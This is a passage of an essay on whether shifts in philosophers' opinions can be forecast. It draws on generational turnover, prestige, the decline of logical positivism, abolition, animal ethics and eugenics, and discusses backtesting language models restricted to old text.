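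Without a panel, researchers often compare age groups, which is riskier. If 60 percent of philosophers in their thirties hold a view but only 40 percent of those in their sixties do, support will rise as the older group retires, provided that people keep their early opinions. But if people tend to give up the view as they age, support in the younger group will fall to 40 percent in thirty years, and overall support won't change. A single survey is consistent with both possibilities. Repeating the survey helps only partly, because events between surveys can also change everyone's opinion. Since a person's birth year is the survey year minus their age, no statistical method can separate the effects of the three without a further assumption.

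Because younger philosophers replace retiring ones, a forecaster could predict part of the change in opinion without reading any philosophy. They could survey doctoral students in 2026 and count the staff due to retire by 2036. A developer should therefore compare a model's forecasts with a forecast made this way, as well as with the no-change baseline.

### Does science advance one funeral at a time?

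The evidence is mostly against the idea that older scientists are slower to accept new theories. The physicist Max Planck may have meant this when he claimed that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are persuaded. One study followed the written opinions of 78 scientists on evolution from 1859 to 1869, and age had no influence on whether they accepted it, according to Hektoen International, an online journal of medical humanities. Another study found that older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones.

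Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, suggest that scientific revolutions are a poor place to look, because scientists can't easily ignore a theory that successful. They studied ordinary biomedical research instead, and asked what happens to a field when one of its leading figures dies early:

1. From 12,935 elite American life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. The median age at death was 61.
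2. They took the articles each of these stars had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. An algorithm then found other articles on the same topic by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts. This produced 3,076 narrow subfields.
3. They matched these with 31,142 subfields in which a similar star had not died.
4. They compared how the number of articles changed after the death with how it changed over the same years in the matched subfields. Trends that affected both groups therefore cancel out.

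After a star scientist's death, former co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer articles in the subfield relative to the comparison group, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. The growth was concentrated in influential work. The number of articles by non-collaborators that ended up among the most-cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the less-cited half hardly changed. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and they drew on newer ideas from outside it.

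The stars don't seem to have blocked outsiders directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on National Institutes of Health grant review panels, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a dominant figure. After the stars died, articles by non-collaborators rose by about 13 percent in the subfields of stars with above-median citations, compared with a statistically insignificant 4 percent in the rest. The growth also appeared weaker where the star's surviving collaborators had influence over funding, though the differences were not always statistically significant.

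This supports Planck's remark less than the title suggests. Most of the effect came from the subfields of stars who died relatively young, and for older stars it was small and uncertain. The entrants were also not necessarily new to science. So the study is mainly evidence about dominance, and age may have little to do with it. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the rise of deep learning, also attributes resistance to new ideas more to the position and influence of established scientists than to their age.

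Other recent work does find an effect of age. A 2026 study in *Science* by Haochuan Cui and colleagues covers 12.5 million scholars who published between 1960 and 2020, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*. As their careers went on, scholars made more new combinations of existing ideas but did less "disruptive" work, the kind that makes later authors stop citing what came before. Co-author James Evans attributes this partly to other people pushing well-known scholars to return to the work that made them famous. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also finds that disruption scores fall with academic age, but gives reasons to doubt that the scores measure a capacity for foundational research.

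### Were the newcomers wrong?

An eminent scientist's death changed what people in the field worked on, even though it was not evidence about biology. The newcomers may still have been right. They may have had good ideas all along and only then found it worthwhile to pursue them in that field. Their work's high citation counts fit this reading, although citations measure influence rather than truth.

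The study doesn't show that the stars were wrong either. The new articles mostly dealt with the subfield's usual questions and didn't radically disrupt earlier work. The entrants' total output didn't rise, because they wrote less on other topics. An earlier version of the paper concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", but the published article calls the implications for society ambiguous, since gatekeeping might help a young field build on shared assumptions.

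Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to other fields, and suggest that fields where people work alone or in very small groups may change more easily. Philosophers mostly write alone and need no laboratory, so a dominant figure may deter fewer of them. But a newcomer to philosophy can't win over doubters with an experiment, which may make a famous opponent more daunting. No one appears to have run the same test on philosophers, although it could be done with journal articles.

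### Prestige in hiring and publishing

Helen De Cruz argues in *Prestige Bias* that academic philosophy favours people and work associated with prestigious institutions, and that this distorts judgements of philosophical quality. She describes this bias as a filter against women, philosophers of colour and philosophers from poorer backgrounds, among others.

Defenders of prestige can say that it is a quick, imperfect sign of ability. A committee with 300 applications can't read everything, and strong departments may attract and train stronger philosophers. De Cruz rejected this defence in a talk whose abstract appears in Daily Nous' *Prestige Bias in Philosophy*. She suspects that philosophers often value prestige for its own sake. Her talk called prestige the first and final hurdle for a more inclusive philosophy, and Leiter Reports answered in 2016 that she might as well have said "excellence".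 The post doesn't deny that harmful prestige bias exists, so the disagreement is about how closely prestige follows quality.

A well-known experiment in psychology provides some direct evidence of bias. Researchers resubmitted articles to the leading journals that had already published them, but under invented names and institutions. The journals rejected most of them. This suggests that the original authors' prestige had influenced reviewers, but the reviewers may also just have been inconsistent. To find out, the researchers would have needed to resubmit some articles with the prestigious affiliations left in place.

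Both sides of this dispute could accept that a few departments may have a large effect on the profession. If ten departments train half of all new staff, and support for a view among their graduates rises from 40 to 80 percent, support among all newcomers rises by 20 points. Once 30 percent of the profession has been replaced, overall support has risen by 6 points, more than three times the typical change in the PhilPapers surveys. A forecaster would need to know what was happening in those ten departments. Whether the change was an improvement depends on whether De Cruz or her critic is right about what the departments' prestige reflects.

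### The rise of analytic philosophy in America

The best-documented case of institutional influence is the rise of analytic philosophy, the tradition most of the surveyed philosophers belong to. In the first half of the twentieth century, it was one of many approaches in the United States. Another was speculative philosophy, which tries to go beyond established opinion, often to give an account of reality as a whole. By the 1960s, analytic philosophers dominated the leading American departments.

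Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *On the emergence of American analytic philosophy*, examined the contents of *The Philosophical Review*, a leading journal run from Cornell, and changes in its editors. They argue that analytic philosophy came to dominate at least partly because the journal's editors promoted it. From about 1948 the journal excluded other approaches. In later work they describe similar takeovers at the British journal *Mind*, from about 1925, and at *The Journal of Philosophy* in the late 1950s.

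If they are right, hiring should show a similar break, and it does in Jonathan Strassfeld's database of hires at eleven prestigious American departments. Before 1950, between 30 and 40 percent of the hires were analytic philosophers. The figure rose to about 70 percent just after 1950 and to between 80 and 90 percent by the 1960s.

A shortage of non-analytic candidates doesn't seem to explain this. Columbia, Yale and Chicago awarded 124 of the 199 doctorates recorded for these departments between 1956 and 1960, and many of the theses, judging by their titles and supervisors, were not analytic. The leading departments were still training non-analytic philosophers, though most of these departments no longer hired them.

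Some historians give other explanations, including the arrival of logical positivists from Europe in the 1930s, affinities between analytic and earlier American philosophy, and the growth of universities after the war. But there were few positivists, and growth alone would only multiply the effect of whatever preference the hiring committees had, as in the doubling example above. John McCumber argues that the anti-communist pressure of the McCarthy years favoured analytic philosophy over more politically engaged rivals. That pressure may well have contributed, although the changes at Cornell seem to have begun before it became serious in 1949.

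*The Analytic Turn in American Philosophy* (Verhaegh 2025) complicates the view that analytic philosophers were the ones who shut others out. At Princeton, Yale and Columbia, established philosophers used hiring and tenure decisions to promote "humanistic" philosophy and hold back the "scientific" kind that was popular with their students. Analytic philosophy advanced there after its fiercest opponents retired, under deans and chairmen who at first tried to balance the two kinds. This fits Planck's remark better than any result from the tests on evolution or geology.

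These accounts agree that hiring decisions mattered but leave open how much the arguments did. An editor who publishes only analytic work may be protecting a faction or may think other work is worse. The students at the three universities may have found the new philosophy more convincing or just more exciting. The case also differs somewhat from the opinion shifts that surveys measure, since "analytic" describes a way of doing philosophy, not an answer to a question. But it determined who would later answer the questions. To predict the shift, a forecaster in 1945 who knew every argument in the journals would still have needed to guess who would edit those journals ten years later.

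### When turnover still follows the arguments

Opinion tracks the truth if philosophers would have reached a different view had the arguments pointed the other way. Opinion that changes through generational replacement can meet this condition. Someone who has defended a theory in three books has a lot to lose by admitting that it fails, but a student reading an objection to it for the first time has nothing to retract. If good arguments mainly persuade students, they change the profession as those students replace older philosophers. To forecast that change well from the arguments, a model would have to judge which ones will convince students.

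But students also need jobs, and the people who decide whether they get them have opinions. Here are two ways in which 60 percent of newcomers could come to hold a view that half of first-year doctoral students hold:

- **Persuasion.** By the end of their studies, 60 percent of the students accept the view, and hiring committees ignore it.
- **Selection.** Half the students still accept the view when they graduate, but committees hire those who accept it 1.5 times as often as those who don't.

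In the second case the arguments had no effect on the students. If the committees had preferred the opposite view equally strongly, 60 percent of newcomers would have rejected this one. The majority view might still be well founded, but that depends entirely on whether the committees had good arguments for their preference.

A survey of staff can't distinguish these cases. Surveying doctoral students when they start, when they finish and after some of them find jobs would work much better, because selection would show up as a difference in views between the graduates who got jobs and those who didn't. It would be harder to tell whether students changed their minds because of a supervisor's arguments or to win the supervisor's approval. Comparing students whose supervisors disagree would show how much supervisors influence their students' views, but not why.

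If 200 philosophers adopt the conclusion of ten colleagues out of deference, their agreement adds no independent evidence for it. Turnover can also remove good arguments, for example when the last person teaching a sound objection retires.

### How prestige enters a model's training text

Language models learn about philosophers' opinions mostly from text, and some philosophers' views take up far more of that text than others'. When a famous philosopher publishes an article, other authors quote and summarise it, and encyclopedias and lecture notes repeat its argument. An equally good article by someone unknown may appear once, behind a paywall. Nobody seems to have measured how large this imbalance is in the training text of any current model.

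If a profession has 1,000 philosophers, and each of the 100 prestigious ones accounts for ten times as much text as each of the others, those 100 account for 53 percent of the text. If 70 percent of the prestigious philosophers and 40 percent of the rest accept a view, its true support is 43 percent, but its support weighted by text is 56 percent. A model that estimated opinion from its training text would then wrongly predict that most philosophers accept the view.

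When philosophers retire or die, they leave the survey population, but their books stay in the training data. A model's estimates of expert opinion can therefore lag behind generational replacement, especially on questions that older philosophers wrote a lot about and newer ones write little about.

A developer can correct the model's starting point by giving it the latest survey result, as in the insect example. Bias in the predicted direction of change is harder to correct, and it might even improve the forecasts. If prestigious departments train most new philosophers, their staff's current views are a good guide to the profession's later views. Training on forecasts would then reward a model for following prestigious philosophers, whether or not they had the better arguments.

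A developer could test whether an author's fame affects a model's judgment of an argument by giving it the same argument twice, attributed once to a famous professor and once to an unknown graduate student. The famous name could reasonably raise the model's forecast of how many philosophers will accept the conclusion, but it shouldn't change the model's assessment of whether the argument is sound.

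## Could past shifts on positivism, slavery and animals have been foreseen?

The PhilPapers surveys cover only eleven years, in which most opinions hardly moved. Larger shifts happened before anyone surveyed philosophers, so we have to reconstruct them from books and historians' work. To test whether anyone could have predicted them, we can imagine a careful reader at an earlier date, with a good library and no knowledge of what came next, and ask what that reader should have expected.

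### What the positivists believed

Logical positivism came from the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met around Moritz Schlick from 1924 to 1936. In *Logical Positivism*, Passmore (1967) states their verification principle as "the meaning of a proposition is the method of verifying it". He gives "The Absolute is beyond time" as an example of a statement the principle makes meaningless, the Absolute being the idealists' name for ultimate reality. The positivists thought denying this was as meaningless as asserting it, and they thought the same about the claim that a world exists independently of our experience. Rudolf Carnap and A. J. Ayer added that "Stealing is wrong" conveys no information and only expresses disapproval or tries to discourage theft.

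The principle would have ruled out physics along with metaphysics, because a law such as "all metals expand when heated" covers an unlimited number of cases and no finite set of observations can verify it completely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle*, some members had given up strict verification by about 1931. In 1935 Carnap officially adopted the weaker requirement of confirmability, that experience could count for or against a statement. But this seemed to let statements like "Either it is raining or the Absolute is not perfect" count as meaningful, since rain would confirm them.

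Passmore also points out that the verification principle, "The meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification", is not a scientific statement, so it looks meaningless by its own standard. The positivists replied that it was a recommendation, but then metaphysicians could refuse to follow it.

### Church's proof

Ayer, a young Oxford philosopher who had attended some of the Circle's discussions, rejected conclusive verification as a test of meaning in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) because no finite number of observations can verify a scientific law. He also rejected conclusive falsifiability, because no finite number of observations can refute "There is at least one red swan". He proposed that a statement is meaningful if, together with some other premises, it implies an observation that those premises don't imply by themselves.

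*Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004), a set of lecture notes, explains Isaiah Berlin's objection that every statement passes Ayer's test. For "The Absolute is lazy", we can add the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, then this is red." Together they imply that this is red, and the added premise alone doesn't imply it.

In the second edition, published in 1946, Ayer restricted the premises:

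- A statement is *directly verifiable* if it reports an observation, or if it can be combined with observation statements to imply a further observation statement that they don't imply alone.
- A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if it can be combined with other premises to imply an observation statement that they don't imply alone. Each of those premises must be directly verifiable, true by definition, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

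A meaningful statement has to be one or the other. Berlin's premise no longer qualifies, but the logician Alonzo Church (1949) showed in a two-page review of the book that the new version fails too. His proof needs three observation statements, none of which implies another. For example:

- p: The cup is red.
- q: The kettle is hot.
- r: The door is open.

Let S be any statement at all, and build a new statement T from these four:

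T = (not p and q) or (r and not S)

If S is "The Absolute is lazy", T is the statement that either the cup isn't red and the kettle is hot, or the door is open and the Absolute isn't lazy.

1. Combine T with p. The cup is red, so the first half of T is false and the second half must be true. It follows that the door is open. Since p alone doesn't imply this, T is directly verifiable.
2. Combine T with S. Now the second half of T is false, so the first half must be true, and the kettle is hot.
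3. If T alone doesn't imply that the kettle is hot, S has made a difference. T is an allowed premise, so S is indirectly verifiable.
4. If T alone does imply that the kettle is hot, its second half must imply it too, because T is true whenever its second half is. So "the door is open" and "not S" together imply that the kettle is hot. The open door alone doesn't, so "not S" is directly verifiable.

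Ayer's criterion counts either S or its denial as meaningful, whatever S is. In the example, step 3 applies because "the kettle is hot" doesn't follow from the door being open and the Absolute being energetic, so "The Absolute is lazy" passes the test.

Carl Hempel, a philosopher close to the Circle, raised another objection. "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" passes the test because it implies that this is red. Suppose the thing is red, and that a statement is meaningful exactly when it is true or false. Then "The Absolute is lazy" is true if the whole sentence is true and false if the whole sentence is false, so it is meaningful too. In papers of 1950 and 1951, Hempel reviewed the attempts to state the criterion and came to think that meaningfulness belongs to whole systems of statements and is a matter of degree.

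In 1951 W. V. Quine attacked another part of the programme in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism". The positivists thought that logic and mathematics were true because of what their terms mean, so observation wasn't needed to justify them. Quine argued that nobody had clearly distinguished such "analytic" truths from "synthetic" ones, which depend on facts.

### What could a reader have predicted?

In 1967 Passmore pronounced logical positivism dead, "or as dead as a philosophical movement ever becomes". A reader in the 1930s could have partly foreseen this, since the main objections were already in print. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the most telling criticisms came from within the Vienna Circle or from sympathetic philosophers.

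By the end of 1949, four exact versions of the criterion had failed, namely conclusive verification, conclusive falsification and Ayer's two attempts. A forecaster who understood no logic could have applied Laplace's rule of succession, a crude formula that estimates the chance of success on the next try as

(successes + 1) ÷ (tries + 2) = (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) = 1/6

Someone who understood Church's proof could have made a better forecast about Ayer's version of the verification principle by giving it almost no chance of surviving. As with Gettier's counterexample, a defender had very little room to deny a premise.

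In his review of the second edition of Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic*, Russell (1947) called the book delightful and wished he had written something like it when he was young. A forecaster who relied on the opinion of famous philosophers would have been encouraged about positivism's prospects. An early review of Ayer and Carnap in the *Virginia Quarterly Review* was a better guide. It remarked that traditional philosophers are hard to convince that they have no subject matter.

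A forecast about "positivism" as a whole would still have been hard to score, because its doctrines have done very differently. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 include questions close to three of them:

| Positivist view | Opinion in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Analytic and synthetic truths are distinct | 62.5% accept the distinction, 25.8% reject it |
| Claims about a mind-independent world are meaningless | 79.5% accept that such a world exists and that we can know about it |
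| Moral judgements don't state facts (Ayer and Carnap, but not Schlick) | 20.7% agree, 69.3% think they can be true or false |

Surprisingly, most philosophers in 2020 still accepted the analytic-synthetic distinction, even though Quine's 1951 essay attacking it is among the most famous in twentieth-century philosophy. Someone who found his argument powerful in 1951 and predicted that the distinction wouldn't survive would have been wrong as of 2020. Opinion may have turned against the distinction for a few decades and later recovered, but no survey from 1970 exists to check this.

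### Exile, the Cold War and Carnap's return

Historians disagree about how much of positivism's decline was due to the arguments. Schlick was shot dead by a student in 1936, and most other members of the Vienna Circle died or emigrated around that time. Exile ended the Circle's meetings but spread its ideas. Carnap and others strongly influenced American philosophy of science, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Empiricism* mentions a Harvard institute that some called the Vienna Circle in exile. Passmore thinks the movement dissolved into a broader empiricism, in which philosophers kept arguing about the same issues.

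Otto Neurath of the Vienna Circle wanted a unified science to serve social reform. In *How the Cold War Transformed Philosophy of Science* (2005), George Reisch argues that anti-communist pressure in the United States made this programme dangerous, and that philosophers of science retreated into technical work. If he is right, a forecaster in 1935 would have needed to foresee McCarthyism to predict what American positivists would become. But Church's proof would have been valid in any political climate, so Reisch's account explains what happened to the movement much better than it explains the fate of the verification principle.

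Some philosophers have disputed that logical positivism is dead. Hempel said in 1991 that it was "just wrong" to call the Vienna Circle's ideas passé, because the standard objections didn't affect Neurath's more pragmatic version. Creath (1995) challenged the common assumption that logical empiricists were extinct, and wondered why so many books kept explaining why they deserved to be. Gemes, in *Logical Content and Empirical Significance*, replies in effect that logical empiricism has come back mainly as an object of historical study.

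Carnap's ideas have fared somewhat better than positivism as a whole. He thought philosophers should replace vague concepts with more exact ones, a method now often seen as a forerunner of "conceptual engineering". In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 39.5 percent of respondents favoured conceptual engineering and 20.6 percent opposed it. A question asking whether positivism would be dead might therefore have resolved yes in 1967 but been disputed in 1995. A question about the verification principle would have avoided most of that dispute.

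### Slavery

For most of recorded history, educated people accepted slavery. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature. A few critics, such as the fourth-century bishop Gregory of Nyssa, condemned slavery. Criticism became much more common in the eighteenth century. Montesquieu mocked the usual defences of slavery in 1748, the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson rejected them, and Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic began to discipline members who traded in slaves.

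In 1785 the University of Cambridge held a Latin essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. Thomas Clarkson won it and was so disturbed by what he had read that he gave up his planned career in the church. Two years later he helped found a London society to end the slave trade. Hundreds of thousands of people signed the society's petitions. Parliament ended the British slave trade in 1807 and passed an Act in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire.

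In Britain, some learned and religious critics seem to have opposed slavery first, followed by the wider public and finally Parliament. But we know about the critics only from what they published. A survey of British moral philosophers in 1780 might have found that most opposed slavery, or that most had never given it much thought.

In the American South, by contrast, learned opinion became more favourable to slavery. Thomas Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary in Virginia, published a long defence of slavery in 1832, and over the following decades Southern writers increasingly described slavery as a positive good. A forecaster who extrapolated from what Southern professors were publishing in 1840 would have expected support for slavery to keep growing.

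The British case also shows that a forecast's accuracy can depend heavily on its time horizon. In 1780 nearly every argument against slavery was already in print, but there was no national campaign. In 1791 the House of Commons rejected abolition of the trade by 163 votes to 88. The next year brought the largest wave of petitions so far, but then war with revolutionary France made reformers look dangerous, and the campaign stalled. A prediction in 1792 that Britain would abolish the trade within five years would have been wrong, but a prediction of twenty years would have been right.

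Historians of the period strongly disagree about what caused abolition. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery when the Caribbean plantations were in decline and industrial capitalists no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still thriving when Parliament ended the slave trade, so Britain acted against its own economic interest.

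David Brion Davis took a position between these in *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Revolution* (1975). He thought that the abolitionists were sincere, but that their ideas spread partly because they suited a new economic order, since condemning slavery made factory wage labour look like freedom by comparison. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown asked why people who had disapproved of slavery for decades finally acted against it. He gave a large role to the American Revolution, when each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing slavery became a way for Britons to prove their virtue.

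These accounts imply that a forecaster should have looked at different evidence. If Williams is right, sugar prices and trade figures were more useful than pamphlets, while Drescher's account suggests that petitions were the better guide. On Brown's account, someone in 1765 could have read all the arguments and still missed the date, because they would first have had to predict a war. But these accounts mostly concern when Parliament would act, and a developer who wants to forecast moral opinion needs to know why people came to judge slavery wrong. The arguments may have mattered more for that than for the timing of the votes.

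### Animals

In a footnote published in 1789, Jeremy Bentham compared the treatment of animals with that of slaves and wrote that "the day may come" when animals acquire the rights that tyranny had denied them. He thought it mattered whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason. He gave no date, so his forecast can never be proved wrong.

Almost two centuries passed before Bentham's argument had much influence on academic philosophy. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argued that equal suffering deserves equal consideration regardless of species, and that factory farming causes enormous suffering for trivial benefits. A reader in 1800 who knew Bentham's footnote and thought the argument sound would have been right to expect philosophers to take it up, but could easily have misjudged the date by 150 years.

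Philosophers are still divided over eating animals. In 2020, 48.0 percent thought it was permissible in ordinary circumstances to eat both animals and animal products. Another 26.5 percent would permit products such as milk and eggs but not meat, and 18.4 percent rejected both. *Young female philosophers must feel bad* (2010), a post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, reports an earlier survey in which 55 percent of respondents born in 1960 or later thought it was morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 35 percent of older respondents. Among women born in 1960 or later, the figure was 81 percent.

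That age gap would suggest that opposition to eating meat will grow as younger generations replace older ones. But the two surveys used different wordings, so their results don't show whether opinion moved between them. Many people, including the post's author, think eating meat is only slightly bad, and they could reasonably answer "bad" in one survey and "permissible" in the other.

The public is much further behind. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* reports that almost 60 percent of surveyed ethics professors thought eating meat was wrong, compared with just under 45 percent of other philosophers and 19.6 percent of professors in other subjects. The three groups differed much less in behavior than in opinion. Outside universities, Faunalytics' *Animals, Food, and Technology Survey 2020* reports that over 70 percent of participants were uncomfortable with animal farming, although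 few people act on that discomfort. As of November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1 percent chance that the United States would prohibit the commercial farming of cows, pigs and chickens for meat before 2041.

The one real forecast we have of philosophers' views on eating animals was poor. Metaculus' *PhilPapers survey mini-series* (2019) asked what share of philosophers in the next PhilPapers survey would say that eating animals and animal products is impermissible. The median forecast of 64 people was 42.7 percent, and the actual figure was 18.4 percent. The wording may explain some of the error. About 45 percent of philosophers rejected eating meat, whether or not they also rejected other animal products, and the forecasters may have been estimating that figure.

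Forecasters did somewhat better on two other questions in the series. They expected 55.8 percent of philosophers to accept human genetic engineering, and Metaculus records a result of 64.2. They also expected 52.7 percent to think that some future AI systems will be conscious, and the result was 39.2. Across the three questions, they missed by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 18.9 for someone who answered 50 percent every time. The forecasters only had to estimate what philosophers already believed, which should be easier than predicting what they will believe in ten years.

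Nobody can yet score a forecast that philosophers will come to reject eating meat. A developer who counted it as correct today would be comparing it with their own expectations. It could be scored later if it included a date and a number, for example that the share of respondents who accept eating both meat and animal products will be below 40 percent in the first PhilPapers survey after 2030.

### The learned case for eugenics

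Eugenics is a less comfortable example than slavery or positivism, where most people today think that opinion moved in the right direction. Francis Galton, an English scientist, coined the word in 1883 for the improvement of human populations by influencing who has children. By the 1920s, biologists, statisticians, economists and social reformers on both the left and the right supported it, and many American universities taught it. Without a survey we can't say whether 70 percent of any profession agreed, but support was broad and respectable.

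Eugenics had terrible consequences. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and the US Supreme Court upheld a similar law in 1927. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people. Germany's 1933 law led to roughly 400,000 forced sterilisations.

A careful reader had access to good objections. The writer G. K. Chesterton published a book against eugenics in 1922, and the Catholic Church condemned compulsory sterilisation in 1930. The most telling objection was a piece of arithmetic. Some inherited conditions appear only in people with two copies of a gene. Suppose that a fraction q of all copies of the gene in a population are the harmful version. Only q² of people then have the condition, and the remaining harmful copies are hidden in healthy carriers. If a government prevented every affected person from having children, the fraction after n generations would be

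q ÷ (1 + nq)

If 1 person in 10,000 has a recessive condition, the gene's frequency, q, is 0.01. Halving q takes 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. The Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett published a similar calculation in 1917. Supporters of sterilisation could reply that more common conditions would decline faster and that even a small reduction was worth having. But the arithmetic badly weakened their claim that sterilisation would soon rid society of hereditary disease.

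Punnett's argument left legislators largely unmoved, and sterilisation laws kept spreading for more than fifteen years. A model that understood the argument in 1917 and expected it to persuade people would have made a worse ten-year forecast than one that simply extrapolated the enthusiasm for eugenics, but probably a better sixty-year forecast. A developer who trained on ten-year forecasts in that period would have rewarded a model for predicting support for eugenics. If the developer also took the forecast as a guide to what was right, the model would have endorsed sterilisation.

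Historians don't agree on why support for eugenics collapsed. The crimes of the Nazis discredited it after 1945, but many geneticists had already abandoned its cruder claims in the 1930s, and compulsory sterilisation continued in Sweden and some American states into the 1970s. It also isn't obvious exactly what philosophers came to reject. The 64.2 percent who accept human genetic engineering were answering a question that didn't involve coercion, so they may condemn what governments did to people in the 1920s without objecting to every attempt to influence heredity.

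### Appiah's three signs

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, proposes a way to recognise practices that later generations will condemn. He gives three signs:

- People have already heard the arguments against the practice. The case against slavery, for instance, had been around for centuries.
- Its defenders tend to appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering moral arguments. They ask how anyone could grow cotton without slaves.
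- Its supporters avoid facts that would disturb them. People who ate sugar grown by slaves didn't think about how it was produced, so abolitionists showed them drawings of slave ships.

As Green (2010), in *What will future generations condemn us for?*, reports, Appiah's four candidates are prisons, the institutional care of the elderly, industrial meat production and damage to the environment. The signs fit the four cases here unevenly:

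| Case | Arguments familiar | Defenders avoid moral arguments | Supporters avoid the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery, 1790 | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Factory-farmed meat, today | Yes | Often, among the public | Yes |
| Eugenics, 1925 | Yes | No | Partly |
| Verification principle, 1936 | Yes | No | No |

Slavery is Appiah's main example of a practice whose defenders avoid moral arguments, but some of them did offer such arguments. They quoted the Bible or Aristotle, and Dew and his successors claimed that slavery was good for the slaves. Kavvanah's *What will future generations condemn us for?* (2010) quotes Appiah's observation that people who eat factory-farmed bacon or chicken rarely try to justify it morally. That seems true of most shoppers. Philosophers who think eating meat is permissible do publish moral arguments, but these usually defend eating meat in general, and many of these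 philosophers oppose factory farms.

Eugenics is the most important failure. In 1925 its supporters didn't appeal to tradition, because their movement was new and they were proud of that. They talked about the suffering of children and the duty to future generations. They did show some convenient ignorance, as did the Supreme Court, which accepted on very thin evidence in Carrie Buck's 1927 case that she came from three generations of "imbeciles". But a reader in 1925 who applied the signs honestly would probably have judged eugenics safe.

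Appiah designed his signs for practices, and they are no use for the verification principle. The positivists constantly gave arguments and found many of the best objections themselves. A forecaster of philosophical theories would do better to look for views whose defenders work hard to repair them and fail every time.

People on opposite sides of a dispute can each argue that the signs support their view. Crisis Magazine's *What's Headed to History's Dustbin* applies them to abortion from a Catholic point of view, but 81.7 percent of philosophers in the 2020 survey thought abortion in the first three months was permissible in ordinary circumstances. Someone convinced that a practice is wrong will find its defenders' moral arguments thin and will interpret an apparent lack of interest as avoidance.

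### Choosing cases by hindsight

Writers on moral progress nearly always start with slavery, because opinion changed and almost everyone now approves of the change. If a backtest contains only cases like this, a model can get a perfect score by always predicting that the reformers will win. Appiah warns that, at the time, abolition was hard to distinguish from causes like Prohibition. Campaigners against alcohol were just as sure that future generations would agree with them. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933.

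The signs look more reliable than they are for the same reason. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people dispute 100 practices today and later generations will condemn ten of them. All three signs are present in nine of those ten and in 36 of the other 90. A historian who studied only the ten condemned practices would think the signs were very reliable. But later generations condemn only nine of the 45 practices that show the signs, or 20 percent. That is still useful to a forecaster, because it is twice the rate for disputed practices in general.

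Adding eugenics to the list doesn't solve this, because we choose it by hindsight too. A developer can't estimate how often learned opinion improves from three successes and one disaster, all picked by hand. That would require lists drawn up at the start of the period, as with Chalmers's big questions. For public morals, a developer could take every cause that people petitioned the British Parliament about in a single year of the 1790s. The slave trade would be one entry among many, including forgotten complaints about taxes and tolls. For philosophy, the list could contain every doctrine that had its own article in a philosophical dictionary published in 1930.

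The developer also needs to choose the forecaster's reading carefully, because a forecaster given only the documents that historians now cite learns from the selection which arguments turned out to matter. For example, a modern reader can easily find Gregory of Nyssa's sermon against slavery because abolition won and people then looked for earlier arguments against slavery. In 1700 the sermon was one of a great many old religious texts, most of them on other subjects.

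## Can a language model that has read only old text test such forecasts?

These backtests require a forecaster who has read widely in work published by 1930 and nothing written since. No living philosopher qualifies, because anyone who can judge the verification principle also knows how philosophers later received it. A language model might qualify if its developer could control what it has read. The developer could tell a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date. A more expensive option is to train a new model on old text alone.

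### Telling a modern model to forget

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, told three models to assume that their knowledge ended on a certain date, then asked about later events. A model succeeded if it answered as though it didn't know about them. On plain questions of fact, the models succeeded 65 to 81 percent of the time.

The models did worse when the question didn't mention the later event but the answer depended on it. To take an invented example, a model with a simulated cutoff of 2019 might be asked whether a large conference will meet in person in the summer of 2020. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that fit the cutoff.

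| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction plus "think step by step" | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39% | 33% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 25% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 61% | 71% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the results worse, perhaps because the reasoning brings up related facts from after the cutoff. The best prompts had the model state its cutoff and recall relevant facts with their dates before answering, but they still failed about a third of the time. None of the three models is among the strongest of 2026, and a newer one might follow the instruction better.

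A question about whether philosophers will still accept the verification principle in 1960 is of this harder kind. It doesn't mention Church or Quine, but anyone who has read them will answer differently. Suppose a modern model ignores what it knows on 70 percent of the questions in a backtest and uses hindsight on the rest. If its honest forecasts are no better than saying 50 percent, they earn a Brier score of 0.25, and its hindsight earns 0. The average is

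0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.175

This is slightly better than the 0.179 that Turtel and colleagues' model reached on real questions after training, but it involves no foresight.

Readers could not tell from the forecasts alone if later text had leaked into the model's training data. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, note that GPT-5.1 describes an airplane as a vehicle "soaring above the clouds". That would be an obvious slip in a simulation of 1875, but a forecast of 15 percent contains no such clue.

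### Models trained only on old text

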